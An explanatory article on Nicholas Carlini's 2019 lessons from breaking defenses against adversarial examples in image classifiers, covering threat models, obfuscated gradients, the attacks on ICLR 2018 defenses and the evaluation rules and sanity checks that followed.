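# Nicholas Carlini's lessons from breaking defenses against adversarial examples

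## The 2019 talk and the problem it addressed

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. For example, a neural network labels a photograph "dog", the attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the network then labels it "truck". Two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, demonstrated such attacks on neural networks in 2013. Several hundred papers then proposed defenses, which are models or added components designed to stay accurate on adversarial examples.

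Most of these defenses were later broken. Nicholas Carlini, then a research scientist at Google Brain, had broken many of them with various co-authors, and he presented the lessons in an invited talk at the USENIX Security conference on 15 August 2019. In the abstract of *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) attributes these failures largely to researchers testing their defenses in ways that could not reveal the faults.

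### What it means for a model to be robust

Any exact claim about a defense needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular label. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most query it. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured by a stated distance. Common choices of distance are L0 (the number of pixels changed), L2 (Euclidean distance) and L∞ (the largest change to any one pixel). Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when the attacker may change each one within the budget.

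The budget ε, which limits how far an attacker may change an input, is a compromise between completeness and ease of formalization. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner presented *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) in two conference talks, and in the one on evaluation they compared two definitions of adversarial examples. The first, "inputs specifically crafted to fool a neural network", is correct but hard to formalize. The second, a misclassified input within distance ε of a natural one, is easy to formalize but incomplete, since real attackers need not keep their changes small. The argument for using the second is that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers too.

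With the budget fixed, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give robustness as a worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here f is the model, x is an input, y is its correct label and D is the distance. The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from y. For each input, the attacker picks the x′ within the budget with the largest loss, and the formula averages these maximum losses over all inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this average is the fraction of inputs on which the attacker can win, and robust accuracy is one minus that fraction.

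The average is easy to estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, but the maximum is hard to find. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures, each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel. A common budget lets the attacker change each of those 3,072 values by up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction. This leaves around $17^{3072}$ candidate images, a number with more than 3,700 digits, which is far too many to check.

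So researchers search instead, and the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves the image a little in the direction that raises the loss, brings it back within the budget if the change is too large, and repeats. The search can miss the true maximum, so accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a defense look much more robust than it is. Proofs can give a lower bound for some networks, but in early 2019 Carlini and colleagues judged that the best unproven defenses appeared to offer orders of magnitude more robustness than anyone could prove.

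### Why a failed attack proves little

Finding one adversarial example within the budget proves that a defense fails on that input, but finding none doesn't prove that it holds, because a poor search could have missed one. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness a "negative goal", since the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. They add that attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in how someone applied them, and a person who hopes the defense will hold is unlikely to look for such a mistake.

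Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would reveal the fault with probability $1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}$, just under 0.1%, and an even chance of seeing a failure would take about 693 million tests. The system would pass almost any ordinary test, but an adversary who can steer toward the failing case can trigger it however rare it is. Attacks are also useful to people who aren't worried about adversaries, because if a capable adversary tries hard to make a system misbehave and cannot, that is strong evidence that it won't misbehave by chance.

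### From ten detectors to a keynote

Much of this argument had already appeared in 2017. Defenses that tried to classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, so researchers had turned to detectors, which only try to flag and reject such inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection schemes from seven recent papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker did not know that a detector was present. The second knew the detector completely. The third knew how the defender had trained the detector but had no access to it, and so attacked a substitute trained the same way, hoping that the resulting adversarial examples would also fool the original.

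Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their authors believed against an attacker who knew nothing about them. One detector, which used the network's inner layers, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from a stronger attack that still wasn't designed to evade it, and it raised false alarms on 28% of natural images.

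None of the ten defenses withstood the fully informed attacker. A network retrained with an extra "adversarial" class flagged 98.5% of attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when the attacker ignored the defense. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

One detector used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across a dataset. Adversarial digits had unusual weight on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black border around MNIST digits, where attacks had been adding faint gray. The difference had looked like a deep property of adversarial examples, but it disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

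The other detector came closest to withstanding attack. It ran each image through the network many times, switching off random parts each time, and flagged the image if the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, and the defense would have looked fairly strong had they stopped there. They found that the function they were optimizing varied too widely in scale for gradient descent to handle. They instead optimized for an image that fooled several fixed copies of the network at once, and success rose to 98%. The defense did make the attack harder, requiring changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, but people still could not see them.

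Carlini and Wagner ended by recommending, among other things, that researchers use strong attacks, show that an attacker who knows about the defense fails, test on more than MNIST, and release their code. They conceded that many of these recommendations might seem obvious, but most of the papers they had examined followed none of them. By 2019, Carlini and Wagner regretted not saying plainly that they had included an attacker unaware of the defense only to show how weak some detectors were, and they asked others to stop citing the paper as support for that threat model.

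In 2018, Athalye and colleagues wholly or partly broke seven of nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their paper won a best paper award at ICML, another such conference, which gave them a second speaking slot. They used all of it to discuss how to evaluate a defense. They wrote in their slides that the purpose of an evaluation is not to show that the defense is right but "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG".

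Carlini published the advice on the web in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) and explained it with an analogy. Suppose someone encrypts messages by shifting every letter 13 places, and an attacker reads them by shifting back 13. The designer changes the shift to 14. The old attack now fails, but the cipher is no more secure. A defense should therefore be tested against an adaptive attack, one that the attacker designs after the defense is fixed and with knowledge of how it works. Carlini also argued that well over half of the more than 200 existing defense papers already described defenses that could stop attacks that did not adapt, so another defense that did the same added nothing.

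By February 2019 the web post had grown into *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Carlini wrote with eight co-authors from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen. The co-authors included people who had built defenses and people who had broken them. Two of them, Aleksander Mądry and Dimitris Tsipras, had helped develop the best-known form of adversarial training, the one defense Carlini would call effective in his August talk.

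### The argument of the talk

Carlini opened by defining a defense as a neural network that is accurate on test data and resists adversarial examples. He gave three examples, each based on a different idea of what is wrong with ordinary networks. Adversarial training is based on the idea that networks do not generalize. The defender attacks the model during training and adds the altered images to the training set with their correct labels, so a 7 altered to pass for a 3 is still labeled a 7. Thermometer encoding is based on the idea that networks are too linear. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that, like a thermometer, fills further as the value rises, so 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Input transformations are based on the assumption that adversarial changes are brittle, so the defender tries to destroy them with random alterations or JPEG compression before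 the image reaches the network.

The slides use a few lines of code to show how to test whether a defense works. In ordinary machine learning, a researcher trains a model, runs `model.evaluate(x_test, y_test)`, and announces a state-of-the-art result if accuracy is above 96%, or goes back to tuning if it isn't. The adversarial version changes one argument, giving `model.evaluate(A(x_test, model), y_test)`, where A is an attack that alters every test input before the model is scored.

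This small change matters a great deal because A takes the model itself as an input. An ordinary test set is the same for every model, so scores are comparable and a higher one is better. Here each new model needs new test data, and the quality of that data depends on how well someone has attacked that model. A high score may therefore be due to a good defense or a bad A. Athalye and colleagues had made the same point the year before, writing, "There is no single test set for security".

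Carlini then set out his lessons in three groups. The first covers which types of defense are effective. The slides list adversarial training, followed by a second class of effective defenses that is left blank. Class Central, a course directory, lists this chapter of the recording as "Empty Set". The joke was a little harsh on provable defenses, since the February paper had already noted that the best of them could certify some small robustness even on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Carlini (2021), in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, later gave certified defenses as the second class.

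Next comes what researchers had learned from breaking things, and here the slides dwell on repairing gradient descent when a defense has made it fail. Carlini gave a wider account in another keynote that year. Carlini, in *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, runs through the broken defenses conference by conference and attaches a lesson to each round from 2016 to 2018:

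- gradient masking, where a model's gradients stop helping the attacker although adversarial examples still exist
- the choice of function for the attack to optimize
- the tendency of adversarial examples to transfer from one model to another
- obfuscated gradients, which are gradient masking that follows from how a defense is built

For 2019, Carlini put only question marks. He proposed judging the field by how much it learns rather than how much robustness it gains. That standard is generous given the repeated failures, but it is probably the only one by which the field had achieved much.

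The last group of slides gives practical advice on evaluation, starting with the instruction to perform an adaptive attack. These slides are almost the same as those in the second ICML talk, with an added test using random noise. Carlini evidently thought the field still needed this advice, and later results supported him. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defenses.

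### The comparison with cryptography

Carlini ended the talk by going back to 1997, when the US government began the search for a new encryption standard that led to AES, the cipher now used almost everywhere. He considered whether work on adversarial examples is where cryptography was in the 1990s, when schemes kept being broken but a sound one was within reach. His answer was "maybe not", for two reasons.

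One difference between the fields is how much failure each tolerates. Carlini borrowed a comparison of these tolerances from David Evans, a security researcher at the University of Virginia, and added the point at which each field would call something broken.

| Field | Attack success rate | Broken if |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ |
| Systems security | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
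| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$ | $2^{0}$ |

A cryptographer expects an attack to succeed about once in $3\times10^{38}$ attempts and abandons the cipher if that rate doubles. In systems security the expected rate is about one in four billion, and one in a million counts as a break. In machine learning, people consider a defense good if it stops half of all attacks and broken if attacks always succeed. In a later interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said that an attacker facing a defense with 70% accuracy under attack has to try about four times. If the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of the four succeeds is $1-0.7^4$, or 76%.

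The rows do not measure quite the same thing, and the machine learning figure has changed over time. Evans (2017), in *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, labeled the column as the chance that random guessing succeeds, and gave $2^{-11}$ and $2^{-6}$ for machine learning. Carlini credited the version in a keynote from the following year, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018). The chance of guessing a 128-bit key follows from its length, whereas $2^{-1}$ looks like a rough summary of how designed attacks fare against the better defenses. The gap is still too wide for any choice of units to close.

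Carlini's other reason concerns the goal itself. The slides show an original image and versions of it at an L2 distortion of 75, and the matching chapters of the recording are titled "L2 Distortion" and "We dont know what we want". The point is probably that the distance between pixel values does not capture which changes should matter. From this Carlini concluded that the field is "crypto pre-Shannon". Claude Shannon gave cryptography a mathematical definition of secrecy in the 1940s. Before that, people designed and broke ciphers without agreeing on what would make a cipher secure.

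Evans took up the phrase within two weeks. *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Evans, 2019) spells out what was missing by listing what cryptographers have: named types of attack, explicit limits on the attacker's computing power, a definition of security under which an intercepted message gives the attacker no advantage, and proofs. The comparison is not exact, because adversarial machine learning does have a precise definition in the ε budget, but Evans had objected in 2018 that this definition limits the attacker in a very unnatural way and treats all adversarial examples as equally valuable. The field's proofs are also weaker than those in cryptography. As Carlini and colleagues point out, they generally show that no adversarial example exists near a specific set of inputs, but not whether one exists near any other input, which is what a user would want to know.

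Three years later, in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Carlini returned to the comparison and was gloomier about the pace of progress. He said AES was "basically perfect" after less than six years, whereas after more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. He did say that researchers who try hard had become very good at knowing how to evaluate a defense correctly.

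## Obfuscated gradients: why weak defenses looked strong

Seven of the nine ICLR defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018 disrupted the gradients PGD uses to find adversarial examples but left the examples themselves in place. PGD then failed to find them, and the defenses' developers took this failure as a sign of robustness.

### How PGD uses the gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to an image is a list with one number per pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Researchers compute gradients with an algorithm called backpropagation when they train networks, adjusting the network's parameters to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. An attacker instead adjusts the image to raise the loss and leaves the parameters fixed. One run of backpropagation computes the rates for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so the search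 takes little computation despite the huge number of candidate images.

For an L∞ budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this PGD step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, α is the step size and S is the set of changes the budget allows. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel value moves up or down by α. The operator Π then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

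The gradient measures only how tiny changes to the current image affect the loss. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying. Values of 0.44 and 0.441 both become 0.4, so a tiny change has no effect, the gradient is zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged. But adding 0.02 raises the pixel to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. The attacker can still change what the network receives, but the gradient no longer shows which direction to change each pixel.

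### Masked gradients and real robustness

Gradient masking sometimes arises during training, when a network learns gradients that point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that necessarily results from a defense's design, whether or not the defender intended it.

A model that only masks its gradients still has adversarial examples within the budget, so an attack that doesn't use the gradient may find them, whereas no attack can find any in a robust model. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes one such attack. The attack randomly shifts every pixel value up or down by a small amount δ, measures the loss, measures it again with every shift reversed, and estimates the slope from the difference. It averages many such estimates before each step. If δ is large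 enough to cross the flat stretches that rounding creates, the estimate is useful even where the true gradient is zero. An attacker can also craft examples on another network and try them on the defended one.

Researchers already knew that gradient masking was an incomplete defense. In a backup slide for the 2018 ICML talk, Athalye and colleagues addressed whether obfuscated gradients were just gradient masking. They answered that if so, seven of nine ICLR defenses wouldn't have relied on them. Obfuscated gradients are technically a kind of gradient masking, as the paper makes clear, so Athalye and colleagues presumably meant that the defenders would have avoided the problem if they had recognized it.

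### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient, and how to attack them

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. Rounding causes them, and so can numerical errors or an operation whose slope is misleading. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defense first processes the image with a function g, such as JPEG compression, and then passes the result to an ordinary classifier f. The processed image must look much like the original or the classifier would lose accuracy, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can therefore treat the slope of g as 1:

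$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the image forward through the real defense and skips g only when computing the gradient. If a faulty layer does not roughly preserve its input, the attacker instead replaces it with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. Each step is slightly off, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the substitute on the forward pass too worked much worse or not at all, because the attacker was then optimizing against a different model.

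BPDA defeated JPEG compression and color-level reduction, two of the five input transformations in one ICLR paper. Gradients also failed on a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how an input's nearest neighbors are spread around it. The gradient is misleading because it is computed from the current neighbors, and these change as the image changes. Instead of repairing the gradient, Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as benign, compared with 98% of natural images. The LID paper had not proposed LID as a defense, but it had argued that LID was hard to evade.

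**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that use randomness when they classify. A gradient computed on one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which attacks the average over the random transformations t that the defense draws from a distribution T:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

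At every step, the attacker samples k new transformations, computes the gradient through each, and uses the average to update the image. For transformations that are both random and non-differentiable, such as rebuilding an image from patches of clean images, Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long computation, g, on the image before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive stages, so a hundred stages with a slope of 0.9 shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size, and a hundred with a slope of 1.1 magnify it nearly 14,000 times. The attacker can avoid the long computation by writing the image as x = h(z) and searching over z, a method called reparameterization. The function h must be differentiable and produce only images that g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z).

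Defense-GAN, a defense for MNIST, uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image of a digit. Before classifying an input, it uses many steps of gradient descent to look for the closest image that G can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched directly for a z whose image was close to the original digit but misclassified. They always found one, and the average distortion was only 1.46 times what an undefended classifier required. Even if Defense-GAN always found the closest image, it would have left these images unchanged, because G had produced them, and misclassified them.

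Defense-GAN's actual projection is imperfect, and its search moved the images enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which left the defense with 55% accuracy. The defense held up partly because its projection did not work as intended. A later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) describes an attack that breaks Defense-GAN within the same distortion bound. It adds random noise to z during the search so that the image still fools the classifier after the defense moves it.

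### The nine defenses at ICLR 2018

In the 2019 talk, Carlini sorted the conference's thirteen defense papers into seven broken, two correct and four out of scope. The written study names only three omissions: two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. The nine it examined claimed white-box robustness without a proof, apart from the special case of LID. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense under its own threat model, using the dataset and budget for which the paper had claimed security. An attacker who exceeds that budget can fool almost anything without testing the original claim.

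| Defense | Gradient problem | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| LID | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
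| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L∞) | 15% |

Budgets are given for pixel values from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8 steps out of 256. The L2 figures are averaged over pixels. The table covers thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend on their own, although the papers that introduced them also proposed combining them with adversarial training.

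Athalye and colleagues count the first six as fully broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. PixelDefend's 9% is about what random guessing would score on CIFAR-10's ten classes. Its creators had claimed 46% accuracy for the defense, which replaces an image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. They had dismissed an attack through the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required, but BPDA works without computing those gradients.

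### Why adversarial training held

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a contest between two optimizations:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The expression after the minimum is the worst-case loss that defines robustness, where δ is the attacker's change and f_θ is the network with parameters θ. The defender looks for the θ that minimizes this loss. In practice, for each batch of training images, the defender runs PGD against the current network from a random starting point within the budget, then updates the parameters so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. The defender attacks the updated network for the next batch, so the network cannot succeed by learning to recognize a fixed set of adversarial images.

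The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained on large perturbations from one-step FGSM, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. The network also has to be large, since small ones trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label.

Their large CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of natural images correctly, down from 95.2% with ordinary training. Under attack with a budget of 8, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps. Athalye and colleagues reported 47% accuracy under their attack, which was no improvement on the defenders' own, and said in the ICML slides that they could not break the defense.

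There was also good evidence that the gradients were useful. PGD examples crafted on an independently trained copy of the network left the original with 64.2% accuracy, so an attacker with full access did much better than one without it. In a separate experiment, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers to suggest that a typical run was missing much worse cases. This is much stronger evidence than one failed attack, though it isn't a proof.

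The network still got more than half of the attacked images wrong. Athalye and colleagues also noted that the method was hard to use on ImageNet and that training on L∞ attacks gave only limited protection against other kinds of change. Cascade adversarial training crafts some of its examples on an earlier model, and its claims held up because they were small. The paper reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget where the method of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70%.

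### Thermometer encoding in full

Thermometer encoding seemed to improve greatly on adversarial training. In the ICLR 2018 paper *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues reported raising the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%.

The encoding replaces a pixel value x with l digits, where digit k is

$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

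With ten digits, a value of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but not 0.7, so its code is 1111110000. Every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 has the same code. The slope is therefore zero within this range, and it is undefined at the thresholds, where a digit flips. As a result, backpropagation can't pass a useful gradient from the digits back to the pixel.

This does freeze some pixels, but the attacker can still change the codes of many others. A budget of 0.031 lets a pixel at 0.66 move only between 0.629 and 0.691, which leaves its code unchanged. A pixel at 0.68, however, can cross 0.7 and flip a digit. If pixel values were evenly spread, more than half of them would be close enough to a threshold for the attacker to flip a digit.

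Ordinary PGD could not run on the digits, so Buckman and colleagues built an attack that searched over the discrete codes. Under this attack, a network with thermometer encoding alone was 50% accurate. Accuracy rose to about 80% when they added adversarial training with seven steps of the same attack.

Athalye and colleagues instead applied BPDA with a smooth substitute for the encoding:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k=\min\left(\max\left(x-k/l,\,0\right),\,1\right)$$

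For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding each number up recovers 1111110000. The printed formula rounds down ("floor"), which would give ten zeros, so it must be a slip. The substitute has a slope of 1 at the first six digits and 0 at the rest, so the pixel's gradient becomes the sum of the gradients at those six digits. The network still receives the true code on the forward pass.

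Against this attack, accuracy with thermometer encoding alone fell from 50% to 0%, and to 1% at half the budget. Athalye and colleagues also trained a network with both thermometer encoding and adversarial training. They reproduced the 80% figure under the original attack, then cut it to 30% with their own. The combination was worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 47%. They attributed this to the weak attack used in training, which left the network unable to cope with a stronger one.

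The original paper already contained evidence that its white-box attack was too weak. Buckman and colleagues tested their network on adversarial examples crafted on a standard adversarially trained network, and accuracy fell to 67%. The white-box attack had left accuracy at 80%, even though an attacker with full access can also use transferred examples. By their own measurements, then, robust accuracy was at most 67%, and the white-box attack must have been failing to find adversarial examples that existed. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the white-box attack lowered accuracy more than transferred examples did, as it should.

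### Randomized resizing

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) based their case for the defense in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* on how much an attacker could compute. The defense resizes a 299-pixel-wide ImageNet picture to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels, then adds a black border at random to bring it to 331. This gives 12,528 possible patterns. They wrote that the strongest attack would consider all of them, but that this was "computationally impossible" and might not even converge. They therefore attacked 21 fixed patterns at once.

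Under that attack, accuracy on the Inception-v3 network fell to 32.8%. This lowest figure came from one-step FGSM, while two iterative attacks left accuracy at 62.9% and 81.3%. An iterative attack with full access should do at least as well as a single step, so the iterative ones were probably getting stuck or fitting too closely to the 21 patterns.

EOT samples a few patterns at each step rather than trying them all. Over many steps, the image comes to fool the network under most patterns, including ones the attacker never sampled. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. They also used a smaller perturbation budget, 0.031 rather than the roughly 0.039 (10/255) used to measure the 32.8%.

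Xie and colleagues had some outside support for their claims. A version of their defense combined with adversarial training came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, where it faced 156 attacks. But the organizers ran the same adversarial images against every entry, so the result is weak evidence that the defense would withstand an attacker who targeted it specifically.

### The mistake in the attack on stochastic activation pruning

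Athalye and colleagues had rebuilt defenses in their own code, so a bug could make a sound defense look broken. On another backup slide from 2018, headed "Did we get it right?", they listed their precautions but acknowledged, "It's possible we didn't". They had reproduced the original claims against the original weak attacks, shown the results to the papers' authors and published their code.

Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random in each layer, with odds that depend on how active each neuron is, and scales up the rest. Its creators had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over ten random runs, fixed a numerical fault caused by dividing by numbers close to zero, and reported that their attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%.

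More than two years later, Dhillon, the defense's first author, joined Carlini to publish a correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). It explains that the rebuilt version had a flaw that made it weaker than the actual defense. The 2018 attack did not work on the correct version, but a new attack using BPDA cut its accuracy to 0.1%.

In his 2019 keynote on progress in the field, Carlini said that "making errors in defense evaluations is okay" but that making them in attack evaluations is not. This is probably because other researchers have a motive to attack a defense that looks too good, whereas few will go back to one that someone has already declared broken. The mistake in the attack on activation pruning went uncorrected for more than two years even though the code was public. The defense was indeed broken, so the count of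 six still stands, but the evidence for this one is the 2020 attack. Averaging over the randomness had not been enough to break it, which suggests that randomness was not the only thing obscuring its gradients.

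## Threat models and checks: the evaluation rules that followed

The 2018 attacks broke defenses whose creators had tested them and believed the results. The 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues gives rules that would let defenders find such faults themselves. Some rules govern what researchers may claim about a defense, and others help them notice when an attack isn't working.

### Claims that someone can refute

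Carlini and colleagues argue that a defense without a threat model is usually either impossible or trivial to refute. If its creators say only that it is "robust", they can dismiss any successful attack as too large to count, or a critic can fool the model by replacing the whole picture. A claim of 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 is specific enough to test. The limits on the attacker should also suit the task. Someone disguising malware has to keep the program working but need not keep the changes small, and gains nothing by making a harmless program look malicious.

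The threat model must also assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, and they keep only the key secret. A defense may hold a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the model. For example, a defense may draw new random numbers for each image, but it may not rely on adding the same secret random vector to every output, because an attacker can recover that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

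Attackers have to respect the threat model too. If a paper claims its defense resists L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attacker has to break it within that limit to refute the claim. Fooling the defense with small L∞ changes may show that it has limited practical value, but doesn't refute the claim.

Finally, defenders should release their code and trained models, because even a careful evaluation can contain a subtle flaw and a short paper can't specify every detail. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses took five times as long as attacking them. They ask for the exact model evaluated in the paper and a one-line script that runs the whole defense on an input. By their count, only one paper re-evaluates earlier defenses for every ten that propose new ones.

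### Sanity checks

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. The 2019 paper includes all five among its checks and adds others, such as doubling the number of iterations. Each check in this table tests a relation that should hold whenever the attacks work properly, so a failed check points to a faulty attack.

| What should happen | Why | What a failure suggests |
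|---|---|---|
| Iterative attacks beat single-step ones | They can keep improving after the first step | The search is getting stuck |
| White-box attacks beat black-box ones | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can | The defense is masking its gradients |
| A larger budget raises success | It still allows every smaller change | The attack is not using its budget well |
| An unbounded attack always succeeds | It could turn the image into a picture of something else | The attack fails for reasons unrelated to robustness |
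| Random search finds nothing new | A directed search should do better than blind sampling | The main attack is missing adversarial examples nearby |
| Doubling the iterations changes nothing | A finished search has little left to gain | The researcher stopped the attack too early |

Two of the ICLR 2018 papers had reported such failures. Single-step attacks beat iterative ones against randomized resizing, and transferred examples beat the white-box attack against thermometer encoding.

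If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the budget and extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero.

They also reject the excuse that an attacker might lack time for more iterations, since few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. Some black-box attacks need more than 100,000 queries, and researchers have occasionally needed a million steps of white-box gradient descent.

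Other checks help locate the fault. If a defense uses randomness, the researcher can fix the random choices and attack again. If the attack still fails, it is probably broken. If a defense has several parts, the researcher can remove the ones meant to provide security and attack what remains. If the remaining model still looks robust, some other part is probably interfering with the attack.

### Counting by image

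A defender who has run several attacks must combine their results. Suppose a model normally classifies four images correctly, but attack A fools it on images 1 and 2, and attack B fools it on image 3.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | fooled | fooled | correct | correct | 50% |
| Attack B | correct | correct | fooled | correct | 75% |
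| Better attack for each image | fooled | fooled | fooled | correct | 25% |

Reporting the worst single attack would give 50%. But a real attacker can use A on some images and B on others, so only image 4 survives. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model is still correct after attack a has altered image x, and 0 if it isn't. The figure to report is the mean over images of the minimum over attacks:

$$\underset{x\in\mathcal{X}}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} f(a(x))=\frac{0+0+0+1}{4}=25\%$$

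The per-image figure is still an upper bound, since a third attack might fool the model on image 4. Carlini and colleagues say that accuracy under the strongest single attack is often close to this figure in practice. Counting by image also prevents claims that one defense is better against attack X and another against attack Y, which mean little if one of the attacks is weak.

### Do the checks work?

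Some researchers began treating the absence of the five warning signs as proof that a defense didn't rely on obfuscated gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers as examples of this and gives a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which shows none of the five signs. This defense adds random noise inside a network and learns during adversarial training how much to add.

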